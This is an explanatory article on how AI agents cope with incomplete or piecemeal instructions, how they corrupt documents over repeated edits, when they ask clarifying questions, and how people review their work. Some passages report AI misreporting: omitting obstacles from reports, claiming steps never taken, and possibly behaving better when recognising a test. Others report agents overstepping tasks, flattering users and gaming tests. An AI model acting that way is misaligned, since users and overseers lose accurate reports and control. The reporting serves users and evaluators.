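Stating every requirement is an imperfect remedy, because models can miss more of them when they appear together. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, the models met them 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same instruction, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o, or about 16 of the 19, and to 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

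Some requirements conflicted, such as one that called for text readers could skim and another that called for a format that made skimming harder. Compliance with many others fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%. The researchers conclude that the models had trouble following so many requirements at once. A long list that includes requirements the model would have met anyway can therefore make it miss one the user cares about. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published instructions without being told to.

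Yang and colleagues therefore built a program that chooses which requirements to state. Each of the 20 requirements can be included or left out, which gives about a million combinations, so the program tests a few, measures how many of the 20 the outputs meet, whether stated or not, and uses the results to choose what to test next. For Llama 3.3, this raised average compliance by 3.8% and shortened the instructions by 41% to 45%. Another program, which rewrote the instruction using feedback on each requirement, raised it by 5.8%. General-purpose tools for improving instructions helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

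These gains are modest, and the programs need a way to test every requirement automatically, which a procurement manager doesn't have. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably handle long lists better, but researchers have found that gaps in an instruction still cause them a lot of trouble.

### What 2026 agents do with the gaps

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or producing a report from access logs. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the rules were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and followed all the intended rules, including any that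 the instruction left out.

| Gap in the instruction | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

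An agent that doesn't know the goal usually fails to finish, which is at least easy to notice. Some of these agents sensibly asked a question and waited, but the experiment gave them no reply, so their runs counted as unfinished. Agents also accomplished less when context was missing or unclear. They processed about 60% more text than with complete instructions, possibly because they were comparing data sources to find the right one.

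Missing rules are more dangerous because the agents finished as often as before. The zero in the last row overstates the problem, since the researchers deliberately provided tools that broke the rules, and an agent can hardly obey a ban on opening a certain file if nobody mentions the ban. But employees rely on unwritten rules all the time, and a reader can't tell from a finished report that the agent used a confidential file to write it.

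GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth out of five when instructions had gaps. A company that picks a model by its score on fully specified tests may therefore pick the wrong one for employees whose requests leave details out.

Agents that run computer systems overreach in the same way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a test that gave agents harmless but vague instructions and varied whether the action, the target and the scope were clear. Across the models and harnesses tested, agents changed the wrong target or did more than the user intended.

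When a request for a research report leaves out details, a model can give a good answer to the wrong question. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions in three existing benchmarks, for example by replacing the technical name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". They gave both versions to GPT-5.4 with search tools and to two smaller models trained for research, then graded the answers against the original question. Answers covered less of what the user wanted when a limit or a technical term was missing, while missing preferences usually had less effect. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A reader who checks the citations could therefore easily miss that the report answers a broader question than the one she had in mind.

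### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People sometimes leave things out because they expect to add them later. The procurement manager might ask for the summary, read it, mention the budget, and then mention the year-end. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how well models handle this. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, according to Microsoft's web page for the project, *Lost in Conversation*.

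The researchers cut 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes and needs 60. An AI model plays the user. It first asks only how long the boy will take to get ready, then reveals at most one further piece per message. If the model being tested answers as soon as it has the speed and the target, it gets three hours. It should change its answer to five hours when the user later mentions the melting.

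Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten attempts per instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. On average, performance was 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces than when it received it whole. To check whether splitting the instruction had lost information, they also gave models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Performance was then 95.1% of the level with the original instruction, so most of the drop came from spreading the instruction over a conversation. Splitting it into just two pieces was enough to lower performance.

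The researchers then separated lost ability from lost consistency. For each instruction, they ranked the ten scores and defined:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores, or roughly how well the model does on a good attempt
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good and bad attempts

Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks, but for the same instruction they scored about 50 points higher in a good conversation than in a bad one.

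The main cause seems to be early assumptions. Models tended to offer a full solution before they had all the information, filled the gaps with guesses, and then built on that solution instead of revising it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. But the two models tested on translation lost almost no performance when each message added two sentences to translate, because new sentences didn't change the translation of earlier ones.

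Several remedies helped only in part. The following scores are for GPT-4o on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 93.0 |
| In pieces | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| In pieces, with a full recap at the end | 76.6 |

The recap works better but is hard to use, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Laban and Hayashi also removed as much randomness as they could from how the model chooses each fragment of its output. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received instructions whole, but unreliability stayed at around 30 when the instructions came in pieces. They advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

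Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop shrank from 39% to 33% in Laban's later tests, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the test and found a drop of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5. These drops look smaller than Laban's partly because they are in percentage points, while Laban's are relative. A fairer comparison is with the older GPT-4o, which lost 19.3 points in the same experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna's loss is about 30% smaller than that.

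Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. It helped a lot when the task was to call software functions but hurt when the task was to write code, presumably because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. It therefore makes sense to start afresh only when a conversation has gone wrong.

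The weakness doesn't appear to be inherent in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models look up documents generally did not remove the drop in performance, though at least one model lost almost none. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to hold back its answer in the early turns, and its accuracy on instructions given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

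All these experiments use simulated users who follow a script. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse, since people misremember, change their minds and sometimes never supply a missing fact. But a real user who sees "three hours" might object that the model has left out the melting, which a scripted user can't do. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

### Whether agents ask

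A model could avoid many wrong assumptions by asking. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 short questions, 575 of which were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to respond, the models nearly always answered without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

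Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing", but the phrase overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. They also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a general tendency to choose that label. The models also date from the GPT-4.1 era. Models asked for clarification even less often when they had relevant passages to read, a finding that is more useful for office work. An attached contract may have the same effect by making a vague request look answerable.

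Agents from late 2025 ask much more often, at least when they have a tool for it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two pieces of information from workplace, coding and tool-use tasks, which gave 285 incomplete versions, and let agents put questions to a simulated user who knew what was missing. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 100% with complete instructions, 47% with gaps, and 78% with gaps and the chance to ask. (The researchers had picked tasks that the model could do, and counted a success if one of three attempts worked.)

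How often agents asked clarifying questions depended heavily on the model and the kind of work. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its tool-use attempts and 81% of its coding attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% of its tool-use attempts and 0% of its coding attempts. An AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included any question, and too little clarification in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

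How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of the runs with gaps, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, so an employer whose agents never ask anything might be able to fix this without changing the model.

Agents also ask about some gaps much more than others. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete instruction. Success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%, overtaking the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal, but success with missing rules would have reached only 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about them. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that agents were more likely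 to ask about a blank than about a vague phrase such as "the file", which often led to confident mistakes.

Developers can train agents to ask more selectively. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that teaches an agent to weigh the value of a question before asking it. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across all instructions, vague and clear, it correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 83.95% of cases and was wrong in about one in six.

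### When a question is worth asking

Assuming is often the right choice, and people do it constantly. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues between people working on a task together and found that they usually acted on a guess instead of asking about ambiguous wording. Some of these ambiguities caused confusion later, and the partners had to resolve them then. Models also guess well in many cases, as the results for format show. In Pu and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79% of the incomplete versions without asking and gained nothing from being able to ask, while GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% when it could ask.

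Asking questions also has drawbacks, and Pu and colleagues list three: the user has to switch attention, the work stops until she answers, and too many questions reduce her confidence in the agent. If an agent asks the procurement manager about length, currency, headings, tone and file format before summarising a contract, it saves her little effort.

A question is worth asking when

p × R > C

where p is the chance that the default is wrong, R is the cost of putting it right, and C is the cost of the interruption. Dividing by R shows how likely a mistake has to be before a question pays: p > C ÷ R.

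Suppose a question takes the procurement manager five minutes to answer. If a summary of the wrong length takes two minutes to fix, asking about length isn't worthwhile even if the default is certain to be wrong. If the wrong cut-off date takes half an hour to fix, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake exceeds about 17%. If the missing schedule would lead to a day of rework on the budget, the agent should ask even if the chance of that is only 2%.

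The harm from a wrong default depends a lot on whether anyone notices it. Suppose the finance director would catch a wrong cut-off date four times out of five and lose ten minutes, but would otherwise build it into the budget and lose an eight-hour day. The average loss is then 104 minutes (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 480), and the agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above roughly 5%. Most of that loss comes from the one case in five that he misses, so an agent should be more willing to ask about things that the reader can't see in the output.

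To some extent, agents already ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two conditions. In one, they told it that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer. In the other, they told it that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked the attentive user 266 questions and the executive 124. The average score rose by 25.6 points with the attentive user and by 16.7 with the executive, so fewer than half the questions produced about two-thirds of the gain. A user who mentions in her instruction that she is busy could therefore save a good deal of time, if she accepts somewhat worse results.

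An agent can often interrupt the user less by looking for the answer itself. Wen and colleagues argue that agents need to learn which missing information they can find by searching and which only the user can provide. Schedule 3 might be in the same folder as the contract, but nothing there is likely to show that the finance director is working on the 2027 budget. The agent can also put its questions in one message, so that it interrupts the user only once.

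A model can also make an assumption and state it, for example by writing "amounts payable from 1 January 2027; Schedule 3 not included" at the top of the summary. Wen and colleagues found that research agents that stated their assumptions often lost more quality than those that noticed no gap. They suggest that the agents noticed mainly the worst gaps, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Nobody in the experiment could respond to the agents, either. In an office, the finance director can read a line like this in a few seconds and redirect the work if necessary.

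The rule fails when the agent doesn't know that something is missing, because it can't estimate the chance of violating a requirement it has never come across. The user has to supply those requirements. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use, then the result they want, and then the inputs. Yang and colleagues' results suggest saying little about format and more about what should happen in special cases.

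The procurement manager could write: "Summarise this supplier contract for the finance director, who is setting the 2027 budget. List what we must still pay after 31 December 2026, in euros. Use only the attached file. If any schedule is missing, name it and don't estimate what it contains." She still leaves the length and layout to the model, but its defaults for those are the most likely to be right and the easiest to fix if they're wrong.

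## How errors enter documents and build up over long tasks

A model can follow a clear, complete instruction and still damage the document. Suppose the procurement manager keeps a file with the terms of 60 supplier contracts, one per row, and asks a model to change the payment period in row 12 from 30 days to 45. The model might make that change correctly but also change the liability cap in row 52 from €250,000 to €25,000.

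Mistakes like this can happen because a model without tools can't change just one number in a file. It has to write out the whole file again, one fragment at a time, and the new version replaces the old one. While copying the 59 rows that nobody asked it to change, it can skip a row, alter a figure or add a plausible row that wasn't in the original.

A model has to copy extremely accurately to reproduce a long file without errors. If it copied each of 4,000 fragments correctly 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole file would be correct only about 67% of the time (0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰).

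A targeted edit should in principle be safer. The model writes a short command, such as one that replaces "30 days" with "45 days" in row 12, and the harness carries it out. The model can still pick the wrong row, but it can't garble the liability cap, because it never rewrites that part of the file. This protection is weaker when the request affects the whole document. If the manager wants the contracts regrouped by type of supplier, the model has to retype every row unless it writes a program to move them.

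### A test that undoes every edit

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this kind of damage with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. Grading an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and paying experts to produce one for every task in dozens of fields would be expensive. DELEGATE-52 instead pairs each edit with its inverse. A model that makes an edit and then undoes it should end up with the original document, so the original serves as the correct version.

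The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, Python code, recipes, genealogy, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (text fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word), five to ten pairs of editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

One environment uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The test runs as follows:

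1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and gives it a score.
4. The merged ledger, with any mistakes it now contains, becomes the starting point for another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

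If the model leaves a transaction out of every file in the first step, it cannot restore it in the second, and the transaction is missing from everything that follows. The model also sees the organisation's chart of accounts, its expense policy and three other documents, which an office assistant might find in the same folder.

Some edits would normally destroy information. For example, nobody can undo a reordering of sections without knowing the original order, so the instruction requires the model to record that order in a separate file.

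Laban and colleagues wrote a scoring program for each domain, because general measures of similarity, including another AI model's judgment, matched the domain scores only moderately well. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

A model that returned the document unchanged would earn a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 editing steps. It classified 93.8% of them as attempts at all or part of the instruction. In 16.7% of all steps, the models attempted only part. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

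### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. These are the average scores for some of them, where 100 means that the document survived perfectly:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
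| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the similarity score fell by about 25% for the best three models and by about 50% across all 19. These drops reflect both missing content and content that is still there but wrong.

The researchers called a model "ready" for a domain if it still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. More than 80% of model-domain combinations ended with a score of 80% or lower.

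Models generally did better with code and highly structured, repetitive files than with ordinary prose or text with a varied vocabulary. Laban and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models are strongest where developers can check answers automatically during training. Earnings statements were among the harder domains, so a model may handle a finance team's reports less reliably than the company's software.

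GPT-5.2 also had more trouble with tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, than with local changes to text. Changing a payment period for the procurement manager is therefore much easier than regrouping her 60 contracts.

A small additional test with images had far worse results. Nine image models edited pictures in six environments. None kept more than 65% after two interactions, and the best kept about 30% after 20.

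### Damage that arrives all at once

Individual documents usually failed suddenly, although the averages declined gradually. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. These failures accounted for about 80% of the damage. In other round trips, the models often restored the document almost perfectly.

Better models had fewer of these collapses and had them later. By the end of the 20-interaction test, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had included at least one collapse, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4 and 80% for GPT-4.1.

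The earlier calculation, which gives each fragment its own small chance of error, is therefore a poor description of what happened. If errors were small and independent, a reviewer could estimate the condition of the whole file from a few rows. Sampling works less well if a model garbles one part of a file badly and leaves the rest intact. Several clean edits in a row also provide limited reassurance, since the next one may fail.

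### Tools, document size and irrelevant files

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out every file in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models a basic harness that let them read and write files and run code. All four did worse with it, by six points on average.

This seems to contradict the idea that targeted edits are safer, but the models often didn't make targeted edits. GPT-4.1 ran code in only 10% of cases and usually wrote the file out by hand:

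| Model | Edited by running code | Final score without tools | Final score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 49.5 | 40.4 |

Having tools lowered scores by about three points for the two models that used code most, and by eight or nine for the two that used it least. Four models are too few to establish the cause, especially since the newer ones are better in other ways too. But the pattern fits the view that tools help when a model uses them to avoid retyping. A drawback of the tools was that the models had to read two to five times as much text, and language models tend to perform worse with longer inputs.

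Targeted edits had little chance to help on these tasks because the researchers deliberately left out anything that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The experiment therefore shows that a basic harness doesn't solve a model's problems with complex restructuring, but it provides much less evidence about small corrections to a long file.

Damage was greater in longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered its score by roughly 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Many commercial contracts are longer than 10,000 tokens, which is about 7,500 words.

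Irrelevant files also did harm. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 points after 20. Someone who ran only a short trial would have concluded that the extra files hardly mattered. Giving a model only the files it needs is an easy precaution when the user knows which ones those are.

### Whether the errors compound

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. If this only means that damage accumulates, their results clearly support it. But compounding can also have a stricter meaning, as with interest on a loan, where the document loses a constant share of its remaining content in every round trip. The score after the first round trip then predicts all the later ones:

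predicted score after *n* round trips = (score after one round trip)ⁿ

Content loss accumulates over repeated round trips, but more slowly than a constant rate implies. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip and 80.9% after ten, whereas a constant rate would have left 72% (0.968¹⁰). GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one and 71.5% after ten, compared with 56% at a constant rate. It lost 5.7% of the content in its first round trip and only 0.8% of what remained in its tenth.

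The loss of content kept slowing in longer runs. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100, so the last 80 did about half as much damage as the first 20. A constant loss of 5.7% per round trip would have left only about 5% of the content by the end. But none of the models tested stopped losing content altogether.

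The experiment doesn't isolate the reasons for the slowdown, so the following explanations are inferences. One is that the average combines easy and difficult documents. Suppose half the documents never lose anything, and the other half lose 11.4% in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten it is 65%, compared with 56% if every document lost 5.7% each time, because half the documents are still intact and the other half have less left to lose.

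The figures on critical failures fit this explanation. About 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip. If every run had faced that risk in every round trip, 78% would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 55% did. Some documents were probably much less likely to fail than others from the start.

Repetition may also slow the loss. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of tasks, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones. A repeated edit may do less damage because what it tends to destroy is already gone. In a separate check, Laban and colleagues found that varied edits did more damage than one edit repeated throughout, which is consistent with this explanation. If repetition explains much of the slowdown, a real document that gets a new kind of edit each time would deteriorate faster than the later stages of the test suggest.

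The scoring could also contribute, because a second mistake in a ledger amount that is already wrong may not lower the score any further. A document that has lost rows is also shorter, which makes it easier to copy.

Some errors led to others. In the worst-scoring round trips, 8% of editing steps were impossible to carry out because earlier mistakes had removed or damaged what the instruction referred to. For instance, a ledger cannot be split by category if an earlier edit deleted the categories. This effect was too weak to make the average loss speed up.

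Because of this slowdown, multiplying the damage from a single edit would greatly overstate the damage GPT-5.4 did over 20 interactions. A short trial can also hide large differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip of two interactions, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but they finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

### What a stress test can and can't predict

DELEGATE-52 simulates an unusually trusting user who never opens the file between edits. In an office, the accountant might notice after the first merge that the totals have changed and go back to the previous version, which would keep the damage out of the next edit. The 25% figure therefore measures how much models damage documents when nobody intervenes, not how much damage remains in work that people check.

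The researchers responded to discussion of the paper in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They call the benchmark a stress test and diagnostic tool, and say it doesn't measure whether users complete their tasks or are satisfied. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and field-specific tools, and that their simple harness doesn't represent such systems. This is a reasonable objection to applying the results to every AI product. However, Microsoft gives no measurements of how much those additions help, so buyers would still have to test a product on their own documents.

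Another limitation of the round-trip method is that it compares only the original ledger with the final one, so its scores don't show whether a model made a mistake while splitting the ledger or while merging it. The scores measure how well content survives rather than the quality of each edit, so a model could sort expenses into the wrong categories and still earn a perfect score if it merged them all back correctly.

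The test is probably easier than real work because its instructions are complete and precise, its documents are short, and each edit takes place in a fresh session. An agent that works for hours in one session can fill its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The software running the agent may then replace the earlier text with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that such summaries can leave out details. A limit that the user set in the first hour could therefore be missing from the input by the fifth. OpenAI's coding tool Codex instead lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes that carry over.

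Laban and colleagues also tested only systems from spring 2026 and earlier, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out. By their count, the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 they tested are 16 months apart, and the score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between them. Current models probably preserve documents considerably better, so the 25% figure is best treated as a measurement of models as of early 2026. The effects of document length and irrelevant files are more likely to persist, though in a weaker form.

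### Errors that leave the document looking normal

A silent error is one that the model doesn't report and that leaves the output looking normal. Most of the damage the best models did in DELEGATE-52 was probably of this type. Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after a round trip. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the damage to corruption, which is content that is present but wrong. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best models mainly corrupted it.

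Deleted content is often easier to notice than altered content. If a ledger had 300 transactions yesterday and has 240 today, counting the rows reveals the problem. If one payment has the wrong date instead, the row count and the total are still correct. Such simple checks may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

Visible failures take less of a reviewer's time than hidden ones, even when both are equally common. Suppose a model processes 100 ledgers and fails on ten. If it stops with an error message each time, the accountant redoes those ten. If it instead returns the ten with one altered amount in each, she has to check all 100 to find them. At 20 minutes per ledger, checking takes more than 33 hours, not including the time to correct the errors.

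She may not know where to look, either. After asking for a new payment period in row 12, the procurement manager would check row 12, but the altered liability cap is in row 52. For a small edit, software can compare the old and new files and list every difference in seconds. But if the model has regrouped all the contracts or converted every amount to another currency, nearly every line will differ, so an ordinary comparison is least useful for the big reorganisations that are hardest for models.

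A silent error also becomes harder to trace as work continues. The next session starts with the altered liability cap, and nothing marks it as wrong. A summary, a risk table and a letter to the supplier might all repeat the figure. If they do, the documents will agree, and comparing them will make the mistake look confirmed. A setup mistake in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch AI became a key finding, and it could have spread in a similar way.

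Sometimes the agent encounters a problem and leaves it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A newer and more capable model can therefore be worse at reporting problems that a reviewer needs to know about.

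The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less reassured by the similar scores. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he interprets a flat score as a sign of falling behind, because he expects tests of this kind to become more misleading over time while the challenges grow. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its reports in ordinary use could omit more than the tests indicate.

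OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the agent can detect some problems that it leaves out of its report. The procurement manager could also ask for a list of any files the agent could not open and any steps it skipped. If Schedule 3 is missing from a contract, she would then have a better chance of finding out before the finance director sets his budget. The request would help much less with a miscopied liability cap, because the model's record of its work usually contains nothing that marks such a mistake.

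## How people correct and redirect AI work

If an agent lists the files it could not open, a procurement manager knows about some problems before she starts reading its work. She still has to find the others and decide whether to fix them herself or have the agent try again.

Most of the work that people can hand to an agent still needs human input or correction. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, estimate that agents could do at least part of the tasks that fill 35.2% of working time worldwide. A person could assign the task and accept the result for only 2.5% of working time. For the remaining 32.7%, someone has to do an essential step or review and correct the output before it is used. Two language models rated the tasks from written descriptions, so these figures are rough estimates of what is feasible, not observations of people at work.

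### The steps of a review

A reviewer decides what to check, detects a fault, works out where it came from, chooses a response, and checks again.

A person checking AI work rarely has time to check every statement, so they should start with those that would do the most harm if wrong and that the reader is least likely to question. In a contract summary for a finance director, that means the amount the company still has to pay. The summary's length is less urgent to check because the director can see for himself if it is too long.

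To detect a fault in the summary, she needs something to compare it with. She can check the price and the end date against the contract, but the contract doesn't show that the company has already paid for 2026. She needs the payment records or her own memory to catch that.

A fault can come from the instruction, the attached files or the model. One test is whether a careful new colleague with the same instruction and files would have made the same mistake. A new colleague might well have reported the full €1.2 million, because nobody mentioned the 2027 budget. That fault comes from the instruction, and the next summary will probably have it too. But a careful colleague wouldn't have turned a liability cap of €250,000 into €25,000, so that error comes from the model.

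The reviewer then has four possible responses:

| Response | When it fits | Example in the contract summary |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Any remaining faults cost less than fixing them | It is a few lines too long |
| Repair by hand | The fault is in one place and she knows the right answer | The liability cap has lost a zero |
| Redirect with a new instruction | The model had the wrong idea of the reader, purpose or scope | The amounts cover the whole contract instead of what remains |
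| Reject | Too little of the work is usable, or she can't tell which parts are | It mixes terms from two drafts |

It is usually better to correct a wrong figure by hand, because a model asked to restore one missing zero in a summary may rewrite the whole text and introduce another error. If the model has misunderstood who the summary is for, the user needs to redirect it. That mistake can affect the headings, the selection of clauses and every total, and a user fixing them all by hand could easily miss a sentence.

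The choice between correcting errors by hand and changing the instructions can depend on how often the error recurs. One missing zero takes seconds to fix. If the same kind of mistake appears in 60 summaries and each takes five minutes to fix, fixing them all takes five hours, and it makes sense to look for an instruction that prevents the mistake.

People find it hardest to reject work after they have put a lot of effort into correcting it. The Epoch AI researcher who commented on a model's article gave up on it only after the second round of comments. It is reasonable to stop when a round of comments leads to about as many new faults as it fixes.

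After redirecting the AI, the reviewer has to check the rest of the document as well as the changes she requested. In the new version, the total may be right but the termination date may have changed.

### One round of comments

Suppose the overview in the first summary puts the minimum purchase at €1.2 million, and a payment table further down has a row for each year from 2026 to 2028. The procurement manager remembers that the company has already paid for 2026 and writes, "Change €1.2 million to €800,000."

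The model changes the figure, but the table still starts in 2026. Her comment gives the answer but not the reason for it, so the model has little basis for changing anything else, and the next contract summary will have the same problem.

She could instead write: "The finance director is setting the 2027 budget. He needs to know what we still have to pay after 31 December 2026, year by year. Redo every amount on that basis, and name any schedule that is missing from the PDF." This gives the AI the requirement it was missing. In a good second version, the AI would drop the 2026 row, move the minimum purchase to the top, and point out that Schedule 3 is missing.

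Comments can't help the model summarise a schedule it doesn't have, so she finds Schedule 3 and attaches it. If the schedule raises the price by 5% each January from 2027, the company owes €420,000 for 2027 and €441,000 for 2028. The total is €861,000, which is €61,000 more than the €800,000 in her first comment. That comment would have replaced one wrong figure with another that looked more trustworthy because a person had supplied it.

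She checks the two multiplications, compares the other clauses with the first version, and accepts the summary. She also adds the sentences about the budget to her template.

### What goes wrong when people delegate

Some faults aren't visible in a finished document at all. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way that its user did not expect. They left out cases where the agent simply wasn't able to do the task. A language model, whose labels the researchers checked on a sample, found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted them into 23 categories and seven groups:

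| Group | What the agent does, for example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running without progress, or stops too early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports a step that it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Acts outside the task, or without asking | 15.7% |
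| Social norms | Flatters the user or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Reveals customers' names to an outsider | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes a test while missing its purpose | 1.9% |

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail, but they show why people want to intervene before an agent finishes. When an agent keeps repeating itself without making progress, reviewing the finished work comes too late to save the time and money. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

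Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of the reports to 20.7%, while the share for termination and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people now give them bigger tasks, on which the models can waste more resources. That is plausible, but a drop in adherence failures would raise the other categories' shares even if the number of reports in those categories had stayed the same.

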